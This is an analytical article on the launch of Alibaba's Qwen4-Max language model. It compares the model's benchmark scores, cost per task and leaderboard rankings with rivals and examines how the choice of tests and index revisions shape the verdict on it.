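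The reports by Schock, 一水 and TecStudio give Qwen4-Max's score on only one component, Terminal-Bench 4.0, so the remaining 1.1 points can't be divided among the others. A deficit of seven percentage points on FrontierCode would account for them, as would a larger deficit in science partly offset by a lead in knowledge work.

Kimi's three-point lead over Qwen4-Max on the index comes mainly from the terminal test, on which it beat every other model. These results give users who do little terminal work no strong reason to prefer Kimi. For users who want an agent to configure servers or repair software from the command line, 67% against 48% is a large difference, and the gap in the index totals understates it.

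### The gap to the American leaders

Terminal-Bench accounts for very little of the gap between Qwen4-Max and the top of the index. In Alibaba's chart, Opus 5.5 leads Qwen4-Max by 11.1 points on Terminal-Bench, which contributes only 1.1 points to its 15-point lead on the index. A perfect Terminal-Bench score would raise Qwen4-Max only to about 48, still below Gemini 4 Argon.

Artificial Analysis published more component scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and these give some idea of where the rest may lie. The next table breaks down Opus 5.5's 12-point lead over Kimi in October. It uses the FrontierCode score that 杨 reports for Kimi and Alibaba's Terminal-Bench score for Opus 5.5. The last row shows the part of the lead that the other rows don't account for.

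| Test | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Weight | Lead of Opus 5.5 in index points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 59% | 34% | 15% | 3.75 |
| HLE-Diamond | 68% | 37% | 10% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 46% | 25.5% | 15% | 3.1 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 61% | 45% | 10% | 1.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 59.6% | 67% | 10% | −0.7 |
| The other four tests together | – | – | 40% | About 1.2 |

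The two science tests account for more than five of the 12 points between Kimi and Opus 5.5, and HLE-Diamond and FrontierCode account for about three each. The other four tests, which cover office work and factual knowledge, have 40% of the weight but account for only about one point in total. Kimi is close to Opus 5.5 on those four tests combined, though it may be well behind on one and ahead on another.

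Outside Terminal-Bench, Qwen4-Max has nearly the same average as Kimi, so it probably loses most of its points on the same kinds of tasks: scientific work, expert questions and writing code that a maintainer would accept. This is an inference, since two models can reach the same average in different ways. If it is right, much of the gap has nothing to do with coding, and the low total is weaker evidence against Alibaba's claim than it appears. FrontierCode would still count against the claim, because it is a coding test and carries more weight than Terminal-Bench.

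Most of the improvement over Qwen3.8-Max also came from outside Terminal-Bench. Alibaba's figures imply a gain of ten to eleven points on that test, which accounts for about one of the nine points the model gained on the index. Alibaba had therefore improved the model on a wide range of work, including tests whose tasks or answers it could not have seen. Raschka warns against crediting such a gain to a model's new design, since training data, later training and reasoning settings also affect the score.

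### Tokens and cost per task

Artificial Analysis also measures the weighted average number of tokens a model uses per task on the index, and their cost. 一水 reports that Qwen4-Max wrote about 105,000 tokens per task, 39% fewer than Qwen3.8-Max's 171,000, and that the average cost fell from $10.02 to $3.27. Both reductions are larger than those Alibaba reported for Work360.

The shorter output explains only a small part of the lower cost. At $4.50 per million tokens, 105,000 output tokens cost $0.47. The older model's 171,000 cost $1.03 at $6.00 per million. Output accounts for about $0.55 of the $6.75 saving, or 8%. The remaining $6.20 comes from input, which fits Schock's statement, attributed to Artificial Analysis, that input tokens make up 85% to 90% of the cost.

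Input dominates because the harness sends the whole session to the model again at every step. Artificial Analysis recorded 14.6 billion input tokens for Qwen3.8-Max over the full index and 151 million output tokens, a ratio of 97 to one. The number of steps has a disproportionate effect on this total. If every step adds the same amount of text *a*, a session of *n* steps sends

*a* × (1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *a* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2

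tokens to the model. On an earlier test of office work, Qwen3.8-Max took 64 steps per task where its predecessor had taken 14, according to The Decoder. The formula predicts about 20 times as much input (2,080*a* against 105*a*), and the actual increase was 15-fold.

The price of repeated input is therefore the most important price for this kind of work, so Alibaba's 70% cut to it matters more than the 25% cut to the ordinary input price. Input cost per task fell 69%, from about $9.00 to $2.80. Lower prices alone could explain this drop only if nearly all the input spending had been on repeated text. Qwen4-Max probably also needed less input, perhaps because it finished in fewer steps, but the cost figures don't show how much each change contributed.

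Qwen4-Max now costs 11% less per task than Kimi K3.1 Pro, which averages $3.68. Some American models are cheaper still, as the table shows. The costs for the American models are from October.

| Model | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55 | $1.27 |
| Qwen4-Max | 43 | $3.27 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | $3.68 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | $6.24 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 34 | $10.02 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | $10.04 |

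GPT-6.1 Sol scores 12 points more than Qwen4-Max at well under half the cost. A model with a low price per token can still be expensive to use if it takes more steps. Qwen4-Max does cost about a third as much per task as Opus 5.5, which may be reason enough to choose it for work that both models can do reliably.

This comparison also depends on the effort setting, and the table shows the American models at max effort. At low effort, Opus 5.5 costs $0.98 per task, which is less than Qwen4-Max, but it scores 35, eight points lower.

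## The Arena and Vals AI rankings

Qwen4-Max did better on Arena's lists than on the Artificial Analysis index, where it scored 43, behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. It placed sixth on Arena's preliminary list for web development, with 1750 points according to 一水. It reportedly also placed sixth for turning images into web pages, with 1674 points, and fourteenth on Agent Arena, Arena's list for agents. Vals AI, which tests models on professional work, ranked it eleventh with 63.2%.

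Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked lower on both Arena lists for which its place is known. It was twelfth in web development and twentieth on the agent list in the week to 15 November, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The table adds the following week's places from the next edition (2026). A dash means that IT之家 gives no place.

| Arena list | Qwen4-Max at launch | Qwen4-Max, 22 November | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 15 November | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 22 November |
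|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web development | 6th (1750) | 9th (1751) | 12th (1687) | 17th (1683) |
| Images to web pages | 6th (1674) | – | – | – |
| Agents | 14th | 18th (7.3%) | 20th (4.83%) | 24th (3.92%) |
| Text | – | – | 24th (1485) | 29th (1482) |

Qwen4-Max lost three places in web development, although its score rose by a point, because GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon joined the list above it that week. It lost four places on the agent list, three of them because the same models entered above it.

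Qwen3.8-Max, the predecessor of Qwen4-Max, entered the web-development list in August in fourth place with 1667 points, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. On 22 November it was twenty-first, although its score had risen slightly to 1670.

### How Arena turns votes into ratings

In the original web-development contest, as Willison described it in *WebDev Arena*, a visitor typed a request, two randomly chosen models each wrote a web page, and the visitor tried both side by side and picked the better one. Willison noted that the contest tested models' use of three web-building tools, React, TypeScript and Tailwind. The current list is broader, and Arena (2026) describes it as covering front-end work (the part of a website that users see), including agentic coding with several steps and tools. By 19 June it had 391,241 votes on 90 models.

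The voters don't know which models they are comparing. According to Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*, Arena shows them pages with errors too, so a model can lose votes for a page that visibly fails. Arena then calculates the ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from paired contests. It gives each model a strength *s*, and the probability that people prefer A to B is

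P(A beats B) = *s*_A / (*s*_A + *s*_B).

A rating is the logarithm of this strength, rescaled. On the chess scale, a rating is 400 × log₁₀ *s* plus a constant. For a lead of *d* points, the expression above then becomes the Elo formula given earlier, 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A computer searches for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. With only two models, if A wins 60 of 100 comparisons, its lead is 400 × log₁₀(0.6/0.4), or about 70 points. With 90 models, the calculation also uses indirect evidence. Voters may rarely have compared Qwen4-Max with Fable 5.1 directly, but they have compared both with GPT-6 Astra and many other models, and those results help to place the two relative to each other. The method fits all the votes together, so their order doesn't affect the ratings, unlike in chess, where ratings change after every game.

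Epoch AI's account doesn't mention the number 400, but Arena's margins of error show that it uses this scale or one very close to it. For a model that meets equally strong opponents whose ratings are already well known, the 95% margin after *n* votes would be

1.96 × 2 × 400 / (ln 10 × √*n*) ≈ 681/√*n*.

On 22 November, Qwen4-Max had 1,797 votes and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 6,022. With an Elo scale factor of 400, those counts give margins of error of ±16.1 and ±8.8 points, which round to the published ±16 and ±9. A scale factor of 800 would make both calculated margins about twice as large.

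The formula can therefore translate Qwen4-Max's leads over its predecessor into votes. On the image list it led Qwen3.8-Max by 35 points:

1 / (1 + 10^(−35/400)) = 0.55.

In web development it had 1750 points, against 1676 for the September version of Qwen3.8-Max, a lead of 74:

1 / (1 + 10^(−74/400)) = 0.60.

People would therefore prefer the new model's web page to the old model's in about 60% of comparisons. That is a clear improvement, but smaller than a reader might expect from the jump from fifteenth place to sixth.

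### Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on the web-development list

Qwen4-Max launched with 1750 points, eight more than Claude Fable 5.1 had the week before (1742). An eight-point lead corresponds to winning 51% of comparisons. The margins were ±8 for Fable 5.1 and ±16 for Qwen4-Max a week after its launch, which combine to about ±18 for the difference (√(8² + 16²) = 17.9), so the two models were effectively tied. If Alibaba based its claim to have beaten Fable 5.1 on this list, the lead could easily have been due to chance.

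On 22 November, Qwen4-Max led Kimi K3.1 Pro by 68 points, nearly four times the combined margin, and would win about 60% of their comparisons. Arena's voters, judging web pages, thus ranked the two models in the opposite order from Artificial Analysis's index. They also ranked Qwen4-Max well behind Anthropic's best models, Fable 5.2 (1824 points) and Opus 5.5 (1819 points). It would win about 40% of comparisons with either model.

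The margins also make Qwen4-Max's exact place uncertain. Arena has published a range of possible places beside each model's rank. For example, the *WebDev Leaderboard* (2025), published when Arena was called LMArena, listed a range of seventh to thirteenth for the model in seventh place. On the 22 November list, Qwen4-Max's rating was between 1735 and 1767. Only Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 had ranges entirely above that, and the range of GPT-6.1 Sol, in tenth place, overlapped with it. Qwen4-Max's true place could therefore have been anywhere from third to tenth, or somewhat lower.

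### The agent and text lists

Agent Arena uses percentages, so the formula for shares of wins doesn't apply to it. Its main figure is net improvement, which IT之家 lists beside separate measures of how often users confirmed that a task succeeded, how praise compared with complaints, and how controllable the model was.

On 22 November, Qwen4-Max had a net improvement of 7.3%, compared with 3.92% for Kimi, 19.12% for Opus 5.5 and 27.44% for Fable 5.2. Qwen4-Max leads Kimi here too, but it is much further behind the best American models than it is in web development. This may be partly because many agentic tasks don't produce an attractive page at the end.

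IT之家 gives no rank for Qwen4-Max on the text list, where people compare written answers. New models need a certain number of votes before they are listed. The older models on the list show how much votes and test results can differ. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8-Max were tied, with 1482 and 1484 points, although Kimi is 12 points ahead on the Artificial Analysis index. Most people's requests are probably easier than research physics or repairs to a large program, and two models can both answer easy requests well.

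### Taste and private testing

A vote can reflect a reasonable preference that has no bearing on whether a model can, say, repair a payment system. In one of the user tests that 一水 collected, a user asked Qwen4-Max and Gemini 4 Hydrogen for a picture of a pelican riding a bicycle. Hydrogen's picture had more detail, including a scarf, a basket and a coastal road, but the user voted for Qwen4-Max because its pelican looked more relaxed.

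Critics of Arena have long argued that voters reward appearance, and IT之家 notes each week that the rankings reflect preferences, not absolute ability. This objection is weaker for web development than for most subjects, because appearance is part of a web page's quality. It still matters for pages with hidden faults, like the booking form described earlier.

Arena addresses this problem mainly through style control. This method adds the length and formatting of each answer to the statistical model, estimates how much they influence votes, and removes that influence from the ratings. Arena introduced it in 2024 and made it the default for its text list in 2025. It works for features a program can count, such as headings and bold type, but a pleasing layout or colour scheme is much harder to separate from the quality of a web page.

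In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Arena let some companies test several private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. A company with more of this data can learn more about what voters ask for and like.

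Private testing can raise a score even if all the versions tested are equally good. Suppose a company tests 27 such versions, and each rating has a margin of error of ±16 points, like Qwen4-Max's. Some ratings will be too high by chance and others too low. On average, the highest will be about 16 points too high, which is twice Qwen4-Max's lead over Fable 5.1.

Arena disputed several of the paper's figures. It replied that it had disclosed its pre-release testing, that this testing was open to all developers, and that helping them find the version people prefer was a legitimate use of it. It also pointed out that it keeps collecting votes after a model's release. These votes gradually lower a rating inflated by luck, but they don't help if a company tunes one version to please voters and releases another. Meta had entered a chat version of Llama 4 that differed from the public model, and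 Arena tightened its rules after this came to light in April 2025. Arena also promised a new method for choosing which models voters see, as the paper had recommended.

There is no evidence that Alibaba tested many versions of Qwen4-Max on Arena. The model's web-development score rose only from 1750 to 1751 in the first week. Fable 5.2's score fell by 14 points in the same week, as its vote count rose from 1,215 to 2,042. Qwen4-Max's stable score is weak evidence that its early result wasn't luck, because the later score probably includes the earlier votes.

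### What the Vals Index measures

Vals AI tests models on fixed tasks, so its ranking doesn't depend on voters' taste. Its *Vals Index* is a weighted average of scores for four kinds of professional work. Out of a total weight of 15.3, finance has 8.0, coding 5.6, legal work 1.2 and tax 0.5.

The weight for tax matches the sector's share of US GDP, about 0.5%, and the other weights appear to be set the same way. Each sector's score is the simple average of its tests, which gives the following shares.

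| Sector | Tests | Share of the index | Share per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Finance Agent v2.1, Excel Modeling Benchmark v1.1 | 52.3% | 26.1% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4, Vibe Code Bench v1.1, Code Migration v1.1 | 36.6% | 12.2% |
| Legal | Legal Research Bench, HLAB v1.1 | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| Tax | Tax Agent Bench | 3.3% | 3.3% |

More than half of the index therefore depends on two finance tests. A ten-point improvement on both finance tests would raise a model's overall score by 5.2 points, compared with 3.7 for the same improvement on all three coding tests. The index includes no science tests, though science makes up a quarter of the Artificial Analysis index. This helps Qwen4-Max if, as seems likely, science accounts for many of the points it loses there.

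The tasks vary even within a sector. Tax Agent Bench contains difficult questions about American corporate tax, and the model has to cite legal authority for its answers. Code Migration includes ten tasks in COBOL, an old programming language that many banks still use. To limit the work of testing, the index uses those ten and only 50 of the benchmark's 120 other tasks. It gives the COBOL tasks a quarter of the weight.

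Vals AI's *About Vals* explains that the company's scores come from test sets it keeps private. Keeping them private protects against contamination, but this protection can't fully apply to Terminal-Bench, because its tasks are public.

For tests that it runs once, Vals AI calculates the margin of error as the standard error, *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of scores across tasks and *n* is the number of tasks. For the 60 tasks from Code Migration, the standard error could be as large as 6.6 percentage points, or 0.8 points on the whole index. Vals AI warns that these margins leave out variation between runs, prompts and settings. Models a point or so apart on the index may therefore be equally good.

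Vals AI also sells tools that test a customer's software after each change and a service that turns a customer's code into a private benchmark, according to Sacra's business profile *Vals AI*. Like Artificial Analysis, it therefore has a business interest in being known for its public rankings.

### Qwen4-Max's place on the Vals Index

The launch-day chart that TecStudio reproduced from the technology site Wccftech shows Qwen4-Max with a score of 63.20%, a cost of $9.33 and a latency of just under 65 minutes. Wccftech described eleventh place as the highest any Chinese model had reached on the index. Kimi K3.1 Pro must therefore have ranked lower, unless Vals AI had not yet tested it.

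Terminal-Bench counts for slightly more on this index than on the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi's lead of about 19 points on that test would give it a 2.3-point advantage here. If Vals AI had tested Kimi, Qwen4-Max would have had to make up those 2.3 points on other tests, most likely in finance, which has the most weight. That would fit the earlier finding that the two models are about equal outside the terminal test.

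Vals AI's *Qwen 3.8 Max* lists the previous model at 56.52%, almost seven points below Qwen4-Max, with a latency of 213 minutes. The two scores may come from different versions of the index, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Latency fell by about 70%, which is probably too much for a version change alone to explain. The drop also fits the shorter outputs that Artificial Analysis measured.

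### Design Arena and SuperCLUE

Design Arena, which is separate from Arena, put Qwen4-Max in the top five for agentic design, according to 一水. The model ranked fourth worldwide for making slides and fifth for spreadsheets. In spreadsheets it was 30 places and 379 points above Qwen3.7-Max, which is two generations older. If Design Arena uses the same scale as Arena, that lead means Qwen4-Max would win about 90% of comparisons with the older model.

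SuperCLUE tests general ability in Chinese. 快科技's *千问、腾讯混元与Kimi并列第一，中文大模型最新榜单公布* (2026) reports that in the results of 18 November, Qwen4-Max scored 61.61 points, Kimi K3.1 Pro 61.46 and Tencent's Hy4 61.01. SuperCLUE treats models less than a point apart as tied, so the three shared first place among Chinese models. Qwen4-Max scored 18.39 points higher than its predecessor. Much of the improvement was in avoiding false statements, where its score rose by 40.56 points to 73.61, the highest among Chinese models. On very long texts it scored 77.80, behind Hy4's 88.86.

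Qwen4-Max and Hy4 both scored 57.69% for agentic coding. That is 15 out of 26, and the other percentages 快科技 gives for this part are also multiples of 1/26, so the test probably has only 26 tasks. Qwen4-Max's gain of 15.38 points would then mean it solved four more tasks. With so few tasks, the standard error of a score can be almost ten points, so the tie is weak evidence that the two models are equally good.

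The September version of Qwen3.8-Max ran out of time on 18 of the 26 coding tasks (69.23%), while Qwen4-Max finished them all. Yet the older model's implied score of 42.31 corresponds to 11 tasks, three more than the eight it completed in time. Some of the tasks that timed out must therefore have earned credit, perhaps because the model had already written a working solution and was still checking it. The average cost per question fell by 87%, to about 1.90 yuan (roughly 28 US cents).

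## How the choice of tests and rivals changes the verdict

A launch table can mislead even if every score is accurate, because the company chooses which tests and competitors to include. Journalists make a similar choice when they write headlines. Three articles covered the same Artificial Analysis results for Qwen4-Max. In their headlines, 一水 emphasized the model's top-tier ability and a 67% cut in costs, Schock called it cheaper but not at the top, and TecStudio highlighted its three-point deficit to Kimi K3.1 Pro.

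### Two tests and several verdicts

Two rows of Alibaba's launch table are enough to show the effect.

| Benchmark | Qwen4-Max | Claude Opus 5.5 | Lead of Qwen4-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 75.7 | 74.2 | 1.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 48.5 | 59.6 | −11.1 |
| Plain average of the two | 62.1 | 66.9 | −4.8 |

Qwen4-Max beats Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE but loses to it on Terminal-Bench, so the verdict depends on which test is reported. Counting first places gives a draw, but the average favours Opus 5.5 because its lead on Terminal-Bench is more than seven times as large as Qwen4-Max's lead on DeepSWE.

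Taking a plain average is also a choice, since it gives both tests the same weight. If DeepSWE has weight *w* and Terminal-Bench has the rest, Qwen4-Max's overall lead is

1.5*w* − 11.1(1 − *w*),

which is positive only if *w* is above 11.1/12.6, or 88%. A buyer would have to care about DeepSWE more than seven times as much as Terminal-Bench for Qwen4-Max to come out ahead. That might suit a team whose agents only make large changes to existing programs, but few others. The average also treats a point on one test as worth the same as a point on the other, although Terminal-Bench 4.0 is clearly the harder test for both models.

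Even the weak result can look good when compared with a different model. The 28% improvement on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in Developpez.com's headline is based on the same score of 48.5, probably compared with Qwen3.8-Max's.

Choosing which tests to publish can also make chance look like a lead. Suppose a company runs its own model and an equally good rival on 16 tests, and the standard error of the difference is four points on each. Its model will come out ahead on about eight tests, and its largest lead will average about seven points (1.77 standard errors). A chart of only its best few results would make the model look clearly better than the rival. The same effect arises in the private testing on Arena that Singh, Nan and colleagues described, where companies pick among versions of a model instead of among tests.

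Alibaba did not go that far, since other models led on twelve of the 16 tests in its launch post. Readers still can't tell how it chose those tests or whether it ran others.

### The choice of Fable 5.1 as a rival

The claim that reached the press compared Qwen4-Max with Claude Fable 5.1, a week after Anthropic had announced Fable 5.2. Fable 5.1 was at least ten weeks old by then. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it first on 4 September, when the company announced version 4.2 of its index.

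Whether Qwen4-Max ranks above Fable depends on the version of Fable. On Arena's web-development list, the most likely source of the claim, Qwen4-Max launched eight points ahead of Fable 5.1 but 88 behind Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 had 1838 points in the week to 15 November. At those ratings, voters would prefer Qwen4-Max's page to Fable 5.2's in about 38% of comparisons.

A launch table can reasonably leave out a week-old model. The company has to run the rival on every test, including many long agentic tasks, and check that its settings are suitable. It also prepares its launch material in advance, and Alibaba opened its preview only two days after Anthropic's announcement. If companies had to test every new competitor first, they might never publish, because new models keep arriving. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the day after Qwen4-Max.

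However, Artificial Analysis had scored Fable 5.2 on all nine of its tests within a week, by 16 November. Alibaba could also have quoted Anthropic's own figures and labelled them as such, or noted that it had finished its comparisons before Fable 5.2 came out.

A company can probably be excused for leaving a week-old rival out of its tests if it states which version it did test. Bloomberg's report in Deccan Chronicle specifies version 5.1, so Alibaba did state the version if the report reflects its wording. But many readers won't know that a newer version exists and will take the sentence to mean that Alibaba has overtaken Anthropic's best model.

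The excuse doesn't work if the claim came from Arena, which had already collected the votes and listed Fable 5.2 before Qwen4-Max joined. Anyone who looked up Qwen4-Max's rank, just above Fable 5.1, could have seen Fable 5.2 higher on the list.

The launch table compared Qwen4-Max with strong rivals, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the top two models on the Artificial Analysis index in October. The press claim used an easier rival, Fable 5.1, which ranked below both.

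### Alibaba's claims for Qwen3.8-Max

Alibaba had made a similar claim for the previous model. It previewed Qwen3.8 on 19 July 2026, during the World AI Conference in Shanghai and three days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. A company post called the model comparable to the leading ones and "second only to Fable 5" (Feng, 2026, *Alibaba previews Qwen3.8, claiming its strength trails only Anthropic’s Fable 5*). Hsiao (2026) noted in the headline of *Alibaba pitches Qwen3.8 Max as 'second only to Fable 5'* that Alibaba had given no benchmarks to prove it.

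The claim implied that Qwen3.8 was better than every other model then available, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8. Two days earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) had listed those three at 59, 57 and 56 points respectively. Outsiders had no figures from Alibaba to check until August.

Alibaba published its scores for Qwen3.8-Max with the release on 2 August. It told reporters that the model edged out Kimi K3 on "key benchmarks", according to Fortune. The Decoder's *Alibaba’s open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks* (2026) describes the results as near or above those of Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in many categories. Qwen3.8-Max scored highest on PaperBench, with 93, but trailed GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 86.6 to 88.8. It reportedly came first in six of the 31 text and coding tests in Alibaba's table,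 including only one of the twelve coding tests.

Some of the other evidence came from tests that Alibaba built itself. In E-Commerce-Bench, a model runs online shops for a simulated year, using anonymised data from Alibaba's own platforms, Taobao and Tmall. Qwen3.8-Max turned 100,000 yuan into 416,252, which was 38% more than the runner-up, GLM 5.2. A company that designs a test chooses what the test rewards, even if it treats every model equally.

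Alibaba also reported that Qwen3.8-Max had beaten 458 of 526 human teams, or 87%, in a machine-learning contest. The same result means that as many as 68 teams did at least as well as the model.

Outside testers soon had their own results, most of which appear in *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*.

| Independent test | Score of Qwen3.8-Max | Place | Models ahead of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 58 | 5th | Kimi K3 (60) and three others |
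| τ³-Banking (simulated bank customers) | 51.3% | 1st | None |
| GDPval-AA v2 (office work) | 1739 | 3rd | Claude Opus 5 (1846), Claude Fable 5 (1743) |
| Arena, images | 1301 | 2nd | Claude Fable 5 (1315) |
| Arena, web development | 1667 | 4th | Claude Opus 5 (1686), Kimi K3 (1675) and one other |

Qwen3.8-Max did rank second to Fable 5 on Arena's image list, but Kimi K3 was ahead of it on the broader index. The Decoder first reported slightly lower index scores, 56 for Qwen3.8-Max and 57 for Kimi K3. A score of 56 would have put Qwen3.8-Max level with Opus 4.8 and behind GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores probably rose because Artificial Analysis updated its grading in August, but Kimi K3 led in both sets.

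The independent tests also showed where the new model had become worse, which a vendor has little reason to include in a launch chart. Qwen4-Max scored ten points lower than Qwen3.7-Max on AA-Omniscience, the test of factual knowledge. It answered about as many questions correctly, but its hallucination rate rose from 23% to 40% because it guessed more often instead of declining to answer.

The outcome resembles that of the Qwen4-Max launch. Both times, Alibaba made a broad claim, other models led on most tests in its own table, and Artificial Analysis ranked Alibaba's model behind Moonshot's. Each model was also a large improvement on its predecessor and did very well on some outside tests. Alibaba was more open the second time because it published scores on launch day instead of two weeks after the claim.

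Two launches are not much evidence of a habit. The Decoder reports that outside tests also tempered Moonshot's claims for Kimi K3, which fell well short of the best Western models in cybersecurity and complex mathematics.

The press can add to the problem by comparing a model with an old rival. On 2 September, NewMaxx (2026) shared a Wccftech headline in *Alibaba’s Qwen-3.8-Max-0902 Debuts With The Weirdest Flex Ever* that an updated Qwen3.8-Max matched Fable 5. Two days later, Fable 5.1 topped the Artificial Analysis index, so the comparison was already out of date. The wording was Wccftech's, though, and may not have been Alibaba's.

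### How version 5 of the index widened the gap

Independent testers also choose their tests, and their choice can affect the verdict as much as a vendor's. On version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index, the best open-weight model was three points behind the leader. When Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 on 27 October, the gap was 12 points, with Claude Opus 5.5 on 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on 46.

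The size of the gap also depended on which models counted as open. Moonshot had promised the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro but had not yet released them. Among models already available to download, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 did best, with 32 points, which made the gap 26. The 12-point figure became correct in early November, when Moonshot released its weights.

Artificial Analysis said it revised its index this autumn mainly to add harder, more realistic tasks, many of them agentic, and to use more private tests so that developers could not tune their models to the questions. The private share of the index rose to 40% with version 4.2 and to 60% with version 5.

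Harder tests can widen a gap even if no model changes any of its answers. The physics test CritPt is a good example, since version 5 leaves out its 30 easiest problems. On the 40 that remain, Opus 5.5 leads Kimi K3.1 Pro by 16 points (61% to 45%). If both models can solve all 30 of the easier problems, their scores on the full set would be

(30 + 0.61 × 40) / 70 = 78% for Opus 5.5, and (30 + 0.45 × 40) / 70 = 69% for Kimi.

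The gap would then be only nine points. Test makers leave out problems that every model solves because this makes differences easier to see, but it also makes those differences look larger.

Version 5 also widened other gaps. The gap between GPT-6.1 Sol's scores at its lowest and highest effort settings grew from 10 to 20 points, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's grew from 20 to 29. If the gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi had grown in the same proportion, it would have risen from three points to between four and six. It might have reached eight, allowing for rounding in the original figure. The rest of the increase probably comes from version 5 testing skills in which Kimi is weaker.

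Most of that weakness is on tests outside the private set. HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science account for nearly seven of the 12 points between Kimi and Opus 5.5. Neither can be part of the private 60%, because FrontierCode 2.0, AA-Briefcase, AA-Omniscience and CritPt already make up 55%, and adding either one would exceed 60%.

This makes it unlikely that Kimi came close to the lead on version 4.3 mainly because its developers had trained it for public questions. If so, the largest gaps should appear on the tests they could not see. Developers may have had little time to prepare for Terminal-Bench-Science, which is new to the index, but that doesn't explain a 31-point deficit on HLE-Diamond, whose questions come from an older exam. The need for harder scientific work and expert knowledge explains the wider gap better than hidden questions do.

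### The complaint about timing

Some users suspect that Artificial Analysis changes its index whenever Chinese models get close to the top. GYIBB's *Qwen4 Max Review (2026)*, which condenses comments from Hacker News and other sites, quotes one who found the timing "quite suspicious" and another who called the index "all but useless". The second commenter still doubted that Qwen4-Max could compete with the best models.

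The dates give the complaint some support.

| Date (2026) | Model releases and tests | Change to the index |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Kimi K3 enters the index in third place | – |
| 2 August | Qwen3.8-Max | – |
| 14 August | GLM-5.3 | – |
| 2–3 September | Updated Qwen3.8-Max; first index results for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | – |
| 4 September | – | Version 4.2 |
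| 23 October | Kimi K3.1 Pro | – |
| 27 October | Cognition launches FrontierCode 2.0 | Version 5 |
| 16 November | Qwen4-Max | – |

Version 4.2 came out two days after an Alibaba release, and version 5 came out four days after a Moonshot release. But strong Chinese models were coming out so often that some overlap was likely. The seven-day windows after the five Chinese releases between mid-July and the end of October cover about a third of that period, so two revisions on random dates would both fall within them about one time in nine. The timing is suggestive at most, especially since people chose the dates to support the pattern after noticing it.

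Kimi K3 counts against the theory. It came within three points of first place in July, but Artificial Analysis didn't introduce version 4.2 of the index until seven weeks later, when new American models had also just appeared. The company said it had held back updates during the summer's major launches, then decided it could not delay any longer. If it revises the index when the leading models advance, some revisions will naturally follow Chinese releases.

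The plan for version 5 was also older than Kimi K3.1 Pro. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis wrote that it had been working on version 5 for months and would increase the private share again. One of the main additions, FrontierCode 2.0, came from another company and became available only on the day of the revision. These facts don't rule out a late change to the weights, which would have taken little time. Artificial Analysis could largely settle that question in future by publishing the weights before it tests the next major model.

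The effects of the changes are only loosely related to nationality. After version 4.2, Moonshot and the Chinese company Z.ai both ranked above Google. Version 5 kept Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every American model. On FrontierCode, Google's Gemini 4 Argon did about as poorly as Kimi, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did better than either.

Version 5 of the index dropped one test that favoured Alibaba, GDPval-AA, on which Qwen3.8-Max had placed third in August. There was a reasonable case for removing it, since AA-Briefcase, which had joined the index in September, also measures office work. Still, Alibaba's models might have done better if the index had kept GDPval-AA.

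One user quoted by GYIBB preferred to use DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench, GDPval and AutomationBench instead, and argued that on these tests Qwen4-Max falls between Claude Sonnet and Opus 5.5 and is very close to the best models. The index that the critics reject also includes versions of Terminal-Bench and AutomationBench, and in Alibaba's own figures, Qwen4-Max is 11 points behind Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench. The four tests also leave out science and factual knowledge, which is defensible for someone who wants a coding agent but gives a narrower picture of the model.

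On balance, the evidence favours Artificial Analysis's explanation over the suspicion that it changed its index to disadvantage Chinese models. But the critics are right that its choices strongly affect how far behind those models appear. Qwen4-Max came out 20 days after version 5, so the revision can't have been a response to the model's results, though it did affect how people received them. Kimi K3.1 Pro was at most three points behind the leader on version 4.3, and Qwen4-Max is about equal to Kimi outside the terminal test. If that also holds for the tests that version 5 removed, Qwen4-Max would probably have been less than ten points behind Opus 5.5 on the old index, instead of 15.

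## How the same test can give different scores

Alibaba's published scores and the outside results mostly come from different tests, so a disagreement between them doesn't show that anyone exaggerated. Checking Alibaba's scores directly requires a test that both Alibaba and an outsider reported for the same models. In the coverage of the launch, Terminal-Bench 4.0 is the only benchmark with a Qwen4-Max score from both.

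| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Alibaba's table | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen4-Max | 48.5 | 48 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro ("Kimi K3.1" in Alibaba's table) | 67.2 | 67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.6 | – |

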